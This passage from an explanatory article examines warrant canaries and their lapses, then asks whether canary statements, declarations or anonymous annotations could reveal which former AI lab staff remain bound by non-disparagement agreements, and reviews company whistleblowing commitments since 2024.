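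The ruling does make detailed canaries less informative. Suppose a company publishes one statement that it has received no national security letters and another that it has received no FISA orders, and then receives its first FISA order. Under the court's reading of the law, it can no longer say that it has received no letters, even though that is still true. It has to remove both statements, so readers can't tell which kind of demand arrived.

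EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference" to claims of national security and urged the Supreme Court to reverse it. It warned that the government could use the same reasoning to gag witnesses or victims of police misconduct. In January 2024, the Court declined to hear the case.

The official reporting bands can also work as a canary. From July 2013 the image-sharing site Pinterest published the line "National Security: 0" every quarter. In 2015 it changed to "0–249" and began reporting every six months, as the law allows for companies that have received a demand. EFF saw a strong implication that Pinterest had received one, since it could otherwise have kept reporting zero. This is probably the safest way to end a canary, because the company neither lies nor falls silent and uses a format that Congress approved. It works only once, though, because the published range would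 stay the same if Pinterest received 200 more demands in the next six months.

### Australia's ban

Australian law bans the canary statement itself, so the question of whether someone can be forced to publish a false one does not arise. A 1995 amendment made it illegal to disclose information about the "existence or non-existence" of an interception warrant. In 2015 Australia applied the same wording to journalist information warrants, which agencies need before they can search a journalist's phone and internet records to identify a source.

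Under these rules, a phone company that truthfully announced "We have received no interception warrants" would commit an offence immediately, before any warrant arrived. The ban covers only certain kinds of warrant, so a canary about other demands may be lawful in Australia. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests*, a course for people who run online services, recommends getting legal advice before publishing a canary, because silently removing one is not legal everywhere.

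The Australian approach protects secrecy well, but it also prevents companies with no secret to keep from accurately reassuring their customers. A similar American law would probably face a stronger First Amendment challenge than the one Twitter brought, because it would apply to companies that had received no secret information from the government.

### What happened when canaries disappeared

A canary can raise a false alarm if a company stops publishing the statement without having received a secret demand. It can also fail to warn readers if the company keeps the statement up despite a demand. More often, the statement changes in an ambiguous way and readers never find out why.

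Apple probably raised a false alarm. In November 2013 it stated that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk. On 18 September 2014 the technology site GigaOm pointed out that Apple's two most recent reports lacked this statement, and some readers concluded that Apple had received such an order. Wexler thought it more likely that Apple had changed the format of its reports. Her explanation is plausible because the government had introduced new reporting ranges in January 2014, though Apple could not have denied receiving an order if it had been under a gag.

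Reddit's canary was missing from the annual report it published in March 2016. Schneier stated as fact that Reddit had received a national security letter. That is likely, but the missing statement doesn't prove it. He also noted that a letter might concern one user or millions, so he could not think of anything useful to do in response.

Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phones and messaging, removed its canary a few months later and called this a "business decision". That may have been true, but a company under a gag order would also have had every reason to give the same explanation, so customers could learn almost nothing from it.

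The best evidence that canaries can work comes from Riseup, a volunteer-run service that provides email to activists. In November 2016 users noticed an unexplained error on its canary page, and Riseup didn't respond when they asked for an update. Some suspected a gag order, which Riseup confirmed in February 2017. The FBI had served it with two sealed warrants, and it could not legally update the canary while they were secret. One warrant concerned a contact address for a gang that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and the other concerned an account used for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

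Riseup's missed canary update correctly indicated that it had received secret orders, but not that they concerned two suspected extortionists. Activists who relied on Riseup could easily have imagined something much worse, such as surveillance of a whole protest movement. The renewed canary no longer stated that Riseup was free of gag orders, so it could not warn readers of a future one.

In February 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, removed a canary from its website. The site's public change log recorded that this was because a state authority had made a "voluntary enquiry" and required confidentiality. The log entry was much more useful than the removal alone because it showed that the removal was deliberate and roughly why it happened, though not which authority was asking or what it wanted. But the entry was also closer to an outright disclosure,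 so an organisation under a strict gag order might not dare to write one.

| Organisation | What readers saw | Explanation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | A sentence missing from two reports | Probably a new report format | Probable false alarm |
| Pinterest, 2015 | "0" became "0–249" | None given | Ambiguous, but a demand is likely |
| Reddit, 2016 | Statement missing from the annual report | None given | Ambiguous, but a demand is likely |
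| Silent Circle, 2016 | Canary removed | "Business decision" | Ambiguous |
| Riseup, 2016 | Renewal late, then different wording | Two sealed FBI warrants | Correct alarm, confirmed three months later |
| Ethereum Foundation, 2024 | Canary removed | A confidential enquiry by a state authority | Correct alarm, explained at once |

### Late renewals

Even careful companies can publish a canary late. SpiderOak's three signers kept their keys on computers with no internet connection to protect them from hackers. The company later said that this made it hard to publish the canary at an exact time, and that delays of a day or two had worried some users. It eventually dropped the canary, saying that customers also found it complicated to check. PiunikaWeb, a small technology site, replied that by the logic of canaries, dropping one means the company has received a government request. That inference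 is too strong, since SpiderOak's reasons were plausible. But stopping for an innocent reason would almost certainly have raised the same suspicion.

Innocent delays can make a lapsed canary weak evidence of a gag order. Suppose 100 companies publish canaries every quarter. This quarter one of them receives its first gag order and stops, while five others miss the date because somebody forgot or was on holiday. Only one of the six companies with lapsed canaries has a gag order, so a reader who suspects any particular one has about a 17% chance of being right. If four of the five late companies catch up within a month, two canaries are still missing and the chance rises to 50%. Readers who wait will therefore make fewer mistakes, but they lose a month in which they could have moved their data.

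Automatic renewal would prevent lapses caused by forgetfulness, but an employee who forgot to stop the renewal would cause a missed alarm, which is worse for customers. Wexler described an alternative in which software warns users directly when anyone opens their data. The provider could switch the warning off before complying with a demand, so a customer could hire an outside service to request the data regularly and check that the warning still appeared.

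### Why missed alarms are hard to find

There is no proven case of a company that kept publishing a canary after it became false. This is weak reassurance, because the gag order that made the statement false would usually keep the evidence secret too. A company might lie because a court ordered it to, or because it feared losing customers.

Narrow wording can also cause a missed alarm without anybody lying. According to Technically Private, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has published six canaries since 2019. In one, the company states that it has never handed over its own or its customers' encryption keys. Cloudflare could give the FBI a customer's account records and that statement would still be true. Companies have an incentive to word canaries narrowly, because a narrow promise is easier to keep and less likely to provoke a legal fight. Customers who don't read a canary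 closely may think it covers more than it does.

Sometimes the person who puts up the statement doesn't know about the demand. One reader commented under West's post that her signs could give people a false sense of security. As libraries share more of their systems, the FBI could get records from the wider network, and the local librarian might never hear of it and would leave the sign up in good faith.

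A canary also fails if nobody checks it. Apple's canary had already been missing from two reports in a row when GigaOm wrote about it. Customers of a smaller company might take even longer to notice.

### Why Canary Watch closed

In early 2015 EFF and four partners set up Canary Watch, a website that checked canaries for everyone. The partners were the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the Calyx Institute, New York University's law school and Harvard's Berkman Center. The site listed 11 canaries at first, 50 after four months and almost 70 by the end. In May 2016 the group stopped adding canaries and monitoring the existing ones.

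EFF said it ended the project because the project had succeeded. It had made canaries far better known, and news of Reddit's missing statement had spread so quickly that the internet seemed able to monitor canaries without a central site. EFF also stated, much as a canary would, that the group had received no court orders or government requests to shut down.

EFF's description of the year's work suggests that monitoring canaries was also very frustrating. Companies published them as web pages, PDFs and even images, some daily and some once a year, which made automatic monitoring difficult. Many updates came days or weeks late, and some never came. Statements moved to new addresses without notice, or disappeared and later came back unchanged. Small changes in grammar might have been deliberate signals or just editing. All this produced many false alarms, and EFF concluded that readers had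 to rely on "speculation and circumstantial evidence".

Technically Private reports that the group had found tracking canaries not worth the work, though EFF's announcement doesn't say that. But companies could fix most of the problems the announcement lists. If they used the same format, published on fixed dates and explained innocent changes in advance, a missing statement would mean much more. Canary Watch had no power to set such rules.

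### The signal in Israel's cloud contract

Unlike a canary, the secret code in Google and Amazon's Project Nimbus contract uses payments. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the companies had to send Israel an amount that showed which country had obtained its data. The amount was 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose telephone code is +1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is +39. If a gag order barred even this signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels, which would reveal that a disclosure had happened but not which country had received the data. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations, and no such payment has become public.

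The payment would be much more informative than a lapsed canary, because Israel would learn which country had obtained its data and would not have to wonder whether somebody had forgotten to update a web page. But if the company forgot to pay, Israel would go on believing its data was safe.

Sending a coded payment would also be harder to defend in an American court than dropping a canary. A company that drops its canary can argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to publish a lie. That argument doesn't apply to a coded payment, because the company could obey the gag order by doing nothing.

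## Can canary statements show which AI lab staff are silenced?

On 30 May 2024, a week after OpenAI began releasing former staff from its non-disparagement clause, the LessWrong user aysja and a co-author tried to work out who was still bound. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they asked all former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so in a comment or an email, and offered to record the answers in a spreadsheet. They called these statements non-disparagement canaries. They reasoned that as more of the people who were free made one, outsiders would learn more about those who had not.

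### The list and the replies

The writers compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, partly with data from the site AI Watch, and estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. They had not seen 500 signatures but assumed that most people signed because refusing could cost them their equity, so the figure probably includes some people who never received the agreement.

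The first version of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted three people who had publicly reported being released from a non-disparagement agreement. At least 12 people on its list worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, and it named nine who held leadership positions. Four of the nine turned out to be free of such an agreement. Beth Barnes of METR reported that OpenAI had released her, while Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that they had never signed one.

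The writers removed those four names and raised their count of releases to five, the final total. Five leaders stayed on the list: Bilva Chandra at the US standards agency NIST, Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, Jack Clark at Anthropic, Jade Leung at the UK AI Safety Institute and Paul Christiano at its US counterpart.

A footnote gives a total of seven people who had publicly reported "not being subject to the terms". It names four: Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, and Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either refused or never received the agreement. The other three may be the original three releases, in which case the writers forgot to update the total. They may instead be Painter, Irving and Zwetsloot, in which case 12 people had declared themselves free, including the five releases. Either way, fewer than 3% of the people on the list had replied.

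### No earlier statement to take down

A company with a warrant canary publishes a statement before it receives any secret demand, and readers watch for the statement to disappear. Most former OpenAI staff had never made a public statement about their contracts, so they had nothing to take down. One of the writers illustrated the difference in a comment with three imaginary people. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

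The evidence comes from comparing employees with each other, so it depends on how many of them make canary statements. A company's lapsed canary can alarm its customers even if no other company has one, but an employee's silence means very little unless most people in the same position have made the statement.

The law is also different for warrant canaries, whose supporters rely on American courts' reluctance to let a government force anyone to lie. One commenter pointed out that a similar argument probably doesn't work against a private company, because the First Amendment doesn't limit what people may promise each other, and contracts can require speech. For example, departing executives sometimes agree to a joint announcement.

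OpenAI would still have had almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against someone bound by its exit contract who refused to post a false canary. No reported term of the contract required signers to make public statements, so staying silent would not have breached it. The commenter also found such a lawsuit hard to imagine, since people may be silent for many reasons besides a contract.

The same commenter warned that companies could write future agreements to counter canary statements. A company might require signers to say, if asked, that nothing restricted them. A court could refuse to enforce that term as unconscionable or against public policy. It would have a stronger reason to refuse if someone was relying on the answer, such as a government agency hiring an evaluator, because courts generally don't enforce promises to commit fraud. To sue, the company would also have to reveal the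 agreement and explain what it had lost when a signer refused to lie. A more realistic danger is that cautious signers would obey the term without testing whether a court would enforce it.

Taking down an existing statement is riskier than never having made one. OpenAI's secrecy clause barred signers from disclosing the agreement's terms "to any other person directly or indirectly". Suppose an employee's website states that no clause stops her from criticising OpenAI, and she deletes the sentence the day after signing the exit papers. Readers would correctly infer one of the terms, and a judge could reasonably call that an indirect disclosure. The 2024 proposal avoided this problem because people who were still bound did not have to do anything.

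### How much silence reveals

The value of the proposal can be worked out with a short formula. Let *p* be the share of former staff who are still bound, and *q* the share of free people who post a canary. If no bound person posts one, then:

*chance that a silent person is bound = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − q))*

Suppose 10% of the 500 people on the list, or 50 people, are still bound. If 1.5% of the other 450 post, which is close to the lower count of replies, that makes about seven posts. Of the 493 people who stay silent, 50 are bound, or 10.1%. A reader who had already guessed 10% would learn almost nothing from the list.

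If 90% of the people who are free to post do so, 405 people post and 95 are silent. Of those 95, 50 are bound, so the chance that a silent person is bound rises to about 53%. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

| Share of free people who post | If 2% are bound | If 10% are bound | If 30% are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.0% | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 17% | 53% | 81% |
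| 99% | 67% | 92% | 98% |

If only 2% of people are bound, most of those who haven't posted are free, even when nine in ten free people have posted. The 2% column may be the closest to the truth for OpenAI since the releases. If so, claiming that someone has been silenced because they haven't posted would usually be a mistake.

The arithmetic also helps to explain why so few people took part. A person who is free to post and does so shows that she is not bound by an agreement, but she barely changes what readers can infer about others. In the example, an eighth post would raise the chance that each remaining silent person is bound from 50 in 493 to 50 in 492. She would be joining a public controversy for a result that depends on hundreds of other people also posting.

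The formula assumes that every canary is true, but people can be wrong about their own contracts. The Google DeepMind staff who had to look up whether theirs contained a lifetime ban could easily have been wrong. Painter allowed for this by writing that he had never "to my knowledge" been in a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. When few people post, one mistake matters a lot. If one bound person had forgotten signing and posted alongside the seven free people, one of the eight declarations would have been false.

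### Why free people said nothing

Some people may have thought that announcing a release would itself break the secrecy clause. The former employee from 2017 kept quiet for that reason until HR gave permission. The former employee admitted they might be unusually pedantic and didn't know whether anyone else was holding back for the same reason.

Different wording could have solved this problem. "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement" reveals that an agreement existed, whereas "I am not under any non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI" is equally true of someone who never signed one. A forum post about recent OpenAI departures quotes a statement by Cullen O'Keefe that is nearly identical to the second. The canary proposal called only for statements from people who "aren't subject to these obligations", so the second wording would have been enough.

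Jacob Hilton, who believed he was in the same category as most former staff, gave four other explanations for their silence in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Some legal ambiguity remained, and OpenAI still had other ways to retaliate. Some people were taking their time over what to say. Most didn't want to be publicly associated with a controversy. Most also didn't want to criticise their former employer, so they may not have thought their own situation mattered much.

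All of these reasons would keep someone quiet even if no agreement bound them. Fear of retaliation would be strongest among those who still owned equity, since OpenAI decided who could take part in its share sales. Many former engineers had presumably never heard of the request either.

The writers found the silence harder to understand among people who evaluate AI companies or work on policy. They considered a non-disparagement obligation disqualifying for most such jobs, so they expected people in them to want to clear up whether they had one. That expectation is fair, but someone could have told their employer privately instead of commenting on a public forum, and a government official may need approval before discussing a company in public.

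People can also show that they are free to speak by openly criticising the company. One commenter argued that Irving clearly wasn't holding back, because he had written critically about OpenAI during the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Another replied that Irving might have been testing how much he could get away with. Irving agreed with the first commenter. He also apologised for "trying to be cute" in an earlier reply and said that he had left before any of his equity vested and had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. He added that he did have an ordinary, time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

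Irving's plain answer was much better evidence than his criticism, because critics aren't necessarily free to speak. Sofia Liguori criticised Google while her contract still forbade it. Irving's answer was also more credible because he mentioned the Alphabet clause. He had evidently considered his other contracts and was willing to disclose one that did bind him.

### Kelsey Piper's evidence

Piper thought the writers were reading too much into the lack of replies. Her main evidence was that the half-dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the releases had all since told her they were free.

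She had met these people before anyone knew whom OpenAI would release, so she couldn't have chosen them for having been released. She also saw no shared trait that would have let OpenAI release them while leaving most others bound. Many more former employees had since confirmed to her that they had been released.

Six people are enough to rule out a large-scale failure to release staff, but not a small one. If half of former staff had still been bound, the chance that six people chosen at random would all be free would have been 1.6%. If 10% had still been bound, it would have been 53%. Piper's further conversations strengthen her case, though she didn't say how many she had.

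Piper also argued that leaving many people out after promising to release them would have been very unpopular, hard to keep secret and not much use to OpenAI. One of the writers agreed that this was helpful context, but was more worried that OpenAI had left out a few key people. Piper's argument is weaker in that case, because a prominent evaluator's silence might be worth more to OpenAI than an ordinary engineer's, and a handful of exceptions would be easier to hide.

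Nobody had taken up Piper's invitation to contact her confidentially, which is the best answer to that worry. Bound people would risk much less by doing so than by posting under their own names, so more of them should be willing to do it. Piper thought it reasonably likely that she would have heard from someone. The lack of replies is better evidence than the lack of canaries, although a very scrupulous signer would still have regarded a private message as a breach.

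### What happened to the nine names

Naming people and asking them directly worked far better than a general invitation. Four of the nine named leaders (44%) ended up with a public answer, compared with less than 3% of the whole list. If 10% of leaders are bound and about half of those who aren't bound reply when named, the table gives a chance of about 18% that a silent leader is bound. Nine people are too few to support a precise figure, but silence after a direct, public question is stronger evidence of being bound than silence from someone who may never have seen the question.

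Piper and Hilton suspected that Anthropic's founders had mutual agreements with OpenAI. That is a better reason to think Clark may still be bound than his failure to comment on a forum.

Garrett Baker set up a market on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, to predict which of the nine people he would learn were free. The market ran until the end of the year. He settled it as free for Irving, Barnes and Painter. By January 2025 the odds for the other six stood at 6% or 7%, and Baker had reported no new information.

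Those prices were bets on whether Baker would receive good evidence before the deadline, not on whether the six people were free. One trader guessed that the six probably weren't bound but wouldn't mention the subject again that year. A casual reader could have concluded that Chandra or Leung was almost certainly silenced, when the price reflected only that traders didn't expect them to comment.

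Baker also had trouble deciding which statements counted. He initially ruled that Barnes's comment didn't show she was free, because he misread it as describing a release from only some of her non-disparagement terms. He corrected himself after she asked what he meant. Another trader quoted Painter's statement but couldn't be sure the account under Painter's name was really Painter's. Barnes's comment helped, because she had written that she was very confident Painter had never been under such an obligation.

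Zwetsloot's entry was still open at 6%, although the original post listed him as not having signed. His answer had been public for months, but the people following the question had apparently missed it or not accepted it. Canary statements are of little use if the people tracking them don't update their records.

### Dated statements and statements on joining

The 2024 proposal had two weaknesses that a different design could reduce. It started after people had already signed agreements, and it asked for a single reply with no renewal date. Someone who posted in June 2024 could join another lab, sign a secret agreement there a year later and leave the old comment online. The comment would still be true of OpenAI, but readers might take it as a general assurance.

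A dated statement with a promised renewal works more like a warrant canary. The formula for silent people still applies, but the free people who stay silent are now those who forget to renew. Suppose that 10% of the people with such statements have since become bound. If 20% of the others forget, someone who doesn't renew has a 36% chance of being bound. If only 5% forget, the chance is 69%. Both are far above 10.1%, because everyone in this group has already shown a willingness to speak.

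The best time to make the first statement is on joining a company. A new employee has no grievance and no exit papers, so the statement wouldn't look like an accusation, especially if everyone who started that month made one. If the company offered her money when she left to accept a secret ban on criticism, she could reply that signing would oblige her to withdraw a public statement, and ask the company to drop the secrecy.

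Before the recent changes, a new recruit at Google DeepMind couldn't truthfully have stated that she was free to criticize the company, because her employment contract banned it. But she would have discovered the ban when she tried to write the statement. No secrecy term has been reported in those contracts, so she could then have told people about the ban directly.

The main weakness of a canary statement is that withdrawing it could count as indirect disclosure, as in the example of the deleted sentence. An employee can reduce this risk by making the statement expire automatically after a year. She could then let it lapse without writing a new one, which is closer to plain silence, though a company could still argue that she had planned the signal in advance.

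### Declarations for evaluators and officials

For a small number of jobs, canary statements don't have to be voluntary. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that people entering independent leadership positions should clearly state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. An AI safety institute or an outside evaluator could make this a condition of employment.

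If an employer requires candidates to declare that they are free to criticise a company, nearly every candidate who is free will do so. If 99% of free candidates make the declaration, no bound candidates do, and 10% of all candidates are bound, then a candidate who doesn't make it has a 92% chance of being bound. The employer could also skip the calculation and not let anyone work on a company unless they confirm that they are free to criticise it. Candidates who can't confirm this would not have to explain why.

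This would also give people bound by an agreement a reason to ask for a release. OpenAI gave the cautious former employee permission to speak after a single email, and a company would look very bad if it refused to release someone a government wanted to hire as an evaluator. A candidate could still lie, but lying to a US federal agency can be a crime, and that would deter people much more than the risk of embarrassment on a forum.

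The same commenter proposed consistently making such people sell their shares, but noted that this would also create odd incentives. If people need a company's permission to sell, requiring a sale also gives that company some control over who can take the job. Before Barnes managed to sell her OpenAI equity, for example, she wanted to give it up in other ways, but OpenAI didn't let her donate it, put it in a charitable fund or give it to another employee. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. An employer could accept a pledge like hers until a sale is possible.

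A compulsory declaration covers only people who apply for these jobs, so the public would learn nothing from it about an engineer who leaves a lab and retires. But it is the most reliable of these designs for people whose judgements about AI companies carry official weight.

### Letting staff annotate company statements

In her comment, Barnes supported Paul Christiano's idea of letting employees anonymously attach caveats to public statements that the company had marked for this purpose.

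This design tests the company's claims rather than the employee's contract. An annotation shows readers an objection without identifying who made it, whereas a canary at best identifies who can't speak and leaves out what they would have said. If a lab had cut its safety tests short, for example, a note saying so might appear beside its claim of thorough testing.

A company could also use the system to check whether any former employees are still bound by non-disparagement clauses. It would mark the sentence "We have released every former employee from every non-disparagement clause", and anyone still bound could anonymously annotate it as false. For this to work, former staff and people with secrecy clauses would need access to the system, and those with secrecy clauses would also need the company's promise that an annotation doesn't count as a breach.

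The lack of annotations would mean something only if staff trusted the system to protect their identity. OpenAI's security team has reportedly searched internal messages to trace leaks, so its employees might not trust a tool that OpenAI runs. An outside body could run it instead, but would need a way to confirm each contributor's employment without disclosing their name. The company would also have to agree to display criticism of itself, and the labs that most need the system would probably be less willing to do this.

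| Design | What silence or a missing statement suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off request to former staff (2024) | Very little, unless most free people reply | Few people reply |
| Dated personal statement, renewed yearly | Possibly a new agreement | People forget, and withdrawing it may be a breach |
| Statement made on joining | Possibly an agreement signed during employment or on leaving | Depends on new staff adopting it together |
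| Compulsory declaration for evaluators and officials | Probably a restriction | Covers few people |
| Anonymous annotations on company statements | That staff have no objection, if they trust the system | Needs the company's cooperation |

A company can make most of these devices unnecessary by letting everyone reveal what they signed, as Anthropic did in 2024. Anyone still bound can then say so, but may keep quiet for the reasons Hilton described.

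### Canaries since 2024

A few people on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, have kept personal canaries since the controversy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, writes on his profile that he has signed "no contracts or agreements whose existence I cannot mention", which he calls a canary. The statement was still there in November 2026, but it has no date.

Daniel Tan, who writes on the Alignment Forum, posted a similar statement dated 11 October 2025. He promised to try to update it at least once a year while it remained true, and credited another user's profile for the idea. His version is more useful than Habryka's because readers know when to expect a renewal. If one is late, by far the most likely explanation is still that he forgot.

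These statements have spread mainly by copying. One LessWrong user originally wrote that the only agreement he remembered signing was an NDA that DeepMind's London office required of visitors, when he went there for lunch in about 2017. After someone criticised his statement as imprecise, he replaced it with Habryka's wording. The original was arguably better, because readers could see what he had signed and judge whether it mattered.

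Habryka's statement covers only agreements whose *existence* is secret, which leaves out most documented cases at AI labs. OpenAI's published exit contract kept its terms secret but not the fact that someone had signed, so a person banned for life from criticising OpenAI could truthfully have posted the statement. So could a DeepMind researcher with a lifetime ban, if her contract had no secrecy term, or a former Anthropic employee whom the company now allows to mention her agreement. The statement would have covered Anthropic's 2022 agreement before the company lifted its secrecy, because the terms explicitly required its existence to be kept secret.

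The same wording can also cause false alarms. Someone who accepts a grant from a donor who wants complete secrecy, or signs a confidential settlement with a landlord, would have to remove the statement even though no AI company was involved.

Lab staff still have no working system of canary statements. Habryka runs a website, so his canary doesn't show what OpenAI or Google asks its researchers to sign. No leading lab is known to have encouraged its employees to publish such statements, and nobody has replaced the spreadsheet for comparing those who post them with those who don't.

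### A model statement

A statement for a former lab employee should name the company, cover the terms that have caused trouble and avoid revealing whether an earlier agreement existed. It might read:

> As of 5 December 2026, no contract or other promise stops me from publicly criticising [company], where I worked from [year] to [year], except that I must protect its confidential information. I have no agreement with [company] whose existence or terms I must keep secret. I [own / do not own] equity in it. This statement expires after one year, and I intend to replace it if it is still true.

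Each part leaves something out:

| Part of the statement | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The date and expiry | Agreements signed up to that day | Anything signed later in the year |
| Freedom to criticise | Non-disparagement clauses, mutual ones and broad non-interference clauses | Whether the person was bound until recently |
| The confidentiality exception | The fact that some information remains secret | What the person knows and can't reveal |
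| No secret agreements | Self-concealing clauses at this company | Secret agreements with other companies or funders |
| Equity | A financial interest in the company | Whether the company might block a sale |

A canary statement also leaves out informal pressure, which Barnes ranked above the non-disparagement clause as a reason researchers keep their criticisms private. An evaluator could truthfully post the whole statement and still say nothing harsh about a lab because she needs its cooperation for her next round of tests.

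Some people who are free in practice to criticise their former employer couldn't honestly use the statement. If OpenAI told a former employee only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, her promise may still exist, so a careful person would hesitate to write that no promise stops her. She could truthfully write "I feel free to criticise OpenAI", but that tells readers less about her legal position. Someone released from the non-disparagement clause but not from the secrecy clause would have to leave out the statement's second sentence.

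If the wording becomes standard, readers who know the full version would notice the missing sentence and infer that the person has a secret agreement. Leaving it out would therefore bring back the risk of indirect disclosure. Before posting a shortened version, she would be wise to ask the company for written permission, as the cautious former employee did.

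## Have company promises made it safe to speak?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all backed away from their non-disparagement clauses, and most leading AI companies now have policies that invite staff to report safety concerns. Whether staff can rely on these promises depends partly on their legal form and partly on how the companies treat people who speak up.

### What a promise not to enforce is worth

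A company can back away from a clause in several ways. It can announce that it won't enforce the clause, as Anthropic did in a forum comment, or tell signers that it "does not intend to enforce" it, as OpenAI wrote to some former staff. It can release people from named clauses, as OpenAI did for other former staff. The company and the employee can also sign an amendment that removes the clause, which Google is reportedly considering for its older London contracts.

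A company's statement that it "does not intend to enforce" a contract does not change the contract. The phrase describes the company's plans when it wrote the letter, so a new chief executive could decide to enforce the contract without making the letter false.

Such a letter still has some value. American courts, like English ones, can stop a company from going back on an assurance that someone has reasonably relied on. If a former employee received OpenAI's letter in May 2024 and published a critical essay that June, she would have a good defence if OpenAI sued her over it, though OpenAI could argue that it had only stated an intention and hadn't made a promise. She would have less protection for a second essay published after OpenAI withdrew the assurance.

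With a release, the company gives up the right itself, so new managers can't simply change their minds. Beth Barnes raised the main doubt about OpenAI's release emails in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, where she noted that her agreement required both sides to sign any change. This is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because a party can usually give up a right that exists for its own benefit. Under section 1541 of California's Civil Code, a written release ends an obligation even if the other person gives nothing in return. OpenAI would also have to argue that its own release had failed because OpenAI hadn't signed it properly. But no court is known to have ruled on these emails, so a cautious person would still ask for a short amendment signed by both sides.

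| Form | If new managers disagree with it | If the contract requires both sides to sign changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | They can withdraw it, at least for future criticism | The clause stays in the contract |
| Letter saying the company doesn't intend to enforce | The same, though the recipient can more easily prove she relied on it | The clause stays in the contract |
| Release from named clauses | The company has probably lost the right for good | Open to argument, but the release is likely to hold |
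| Signed amendment | It binds them | It meets the requirement |

Companies have some good reasons for choosing the weaker forms of promise. OpenAI's exit agreement also contained a waiver of legal claims, so cancelling the whole agreement might have let former staff sue. By stating only an intention, OpenAI could reassure people about the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, and keep the waiver. Speed is a less convincing reason. Emailing hundreds of people is quicker than collecting their signatures, but OpenAI could have sent an amendment it had already signed and let people return it when they liked.

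A company may also want to keep the clause for an extreme case, such as a former executive who writes a damaging memoir. People who aren't sure they are free to speak often say less, which suits a company that dislikes criticism. Outsiders can't tell how much these motives influenced any of the companies.

### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI told former staff it would release them from non-disparagement agreements. Its 13 signatories included seven former and four current OpenAI employees. Five of the former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two and all four current employees signed anonymously. The remaining signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who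 worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any of these companies to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
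2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

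The last principle included a compromise. Once a company had an adequate anonymous process, the signatories accepted that staff should use it first.

None of the leading companies is known to have adopted all four principles as written, so the best guide to each company's position on them is its contracts and policies.

### Criticism and equity

Anthropic has come closest to the first principle. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains the 2024 promise not to let non-disparagement clauses stop people from raising safety concerns, and applies it to job candidates as well as current and former employees.

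How long that promise will last is less certain. It survived a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026, but Anthropic's change log (2026) lists three further versions by the end of May. The rewrite weakened an earlier commitment to pause development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies on safety. Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting a trust that appoints some of the board's members, and the company must publish the change. Employees would therefore learn if the promise were removed, but they probably couldn't prevent it.

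OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, that its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones, the same exception it made in 2024. OpenAI's promises about vested equity and share sales are also relevant to the first principle, but the company could change them.

Google no longer binds new hires after they leave, but people with older contracts have only its assurance. Meta is still enforcing its clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir, and in 2026 her lawyer said he couldn't promote the book either. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought this enforcement undermined it.

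### Anonymous reporting

OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, two months before the letter. According to the policy OpenAI (2026) published in January, the company can exchange messages with the person reporting without learning who they are, and has no access to identifying data. The letter had called for a *verifiably* anonymous process, but staff have no way to check OpenAI's claims.

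OpenAI's compliance team receives these reports. If a report concerns AI safety, the team consults experts and may pass it to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. The policy describes this as a check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, not a formal investigation. Suppose a researcher believes that senior managers understood a model's dangers and released it anyway. The compliance team could conclude that the right people had made the decision and tell her the review was over, without deciding whether the release was reckless.

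Anthropic gives staff a more direct route to its board. They can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and can choose to send the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the official in charge of the policy. If the report is about that official, at least one board member must receive it. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such reports. The letter asked for a route to an independent expert organisation, but neither company is known to offer one.

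### Going public

Some employees have openly criticised their companies and kept their jobs, at least for a while. Two research leaders at Anthropic publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warnings when he resigned in September 2026. But a company that tolerates criticism from senior researchers hasn't necessarily given other employees a right to criticise it.

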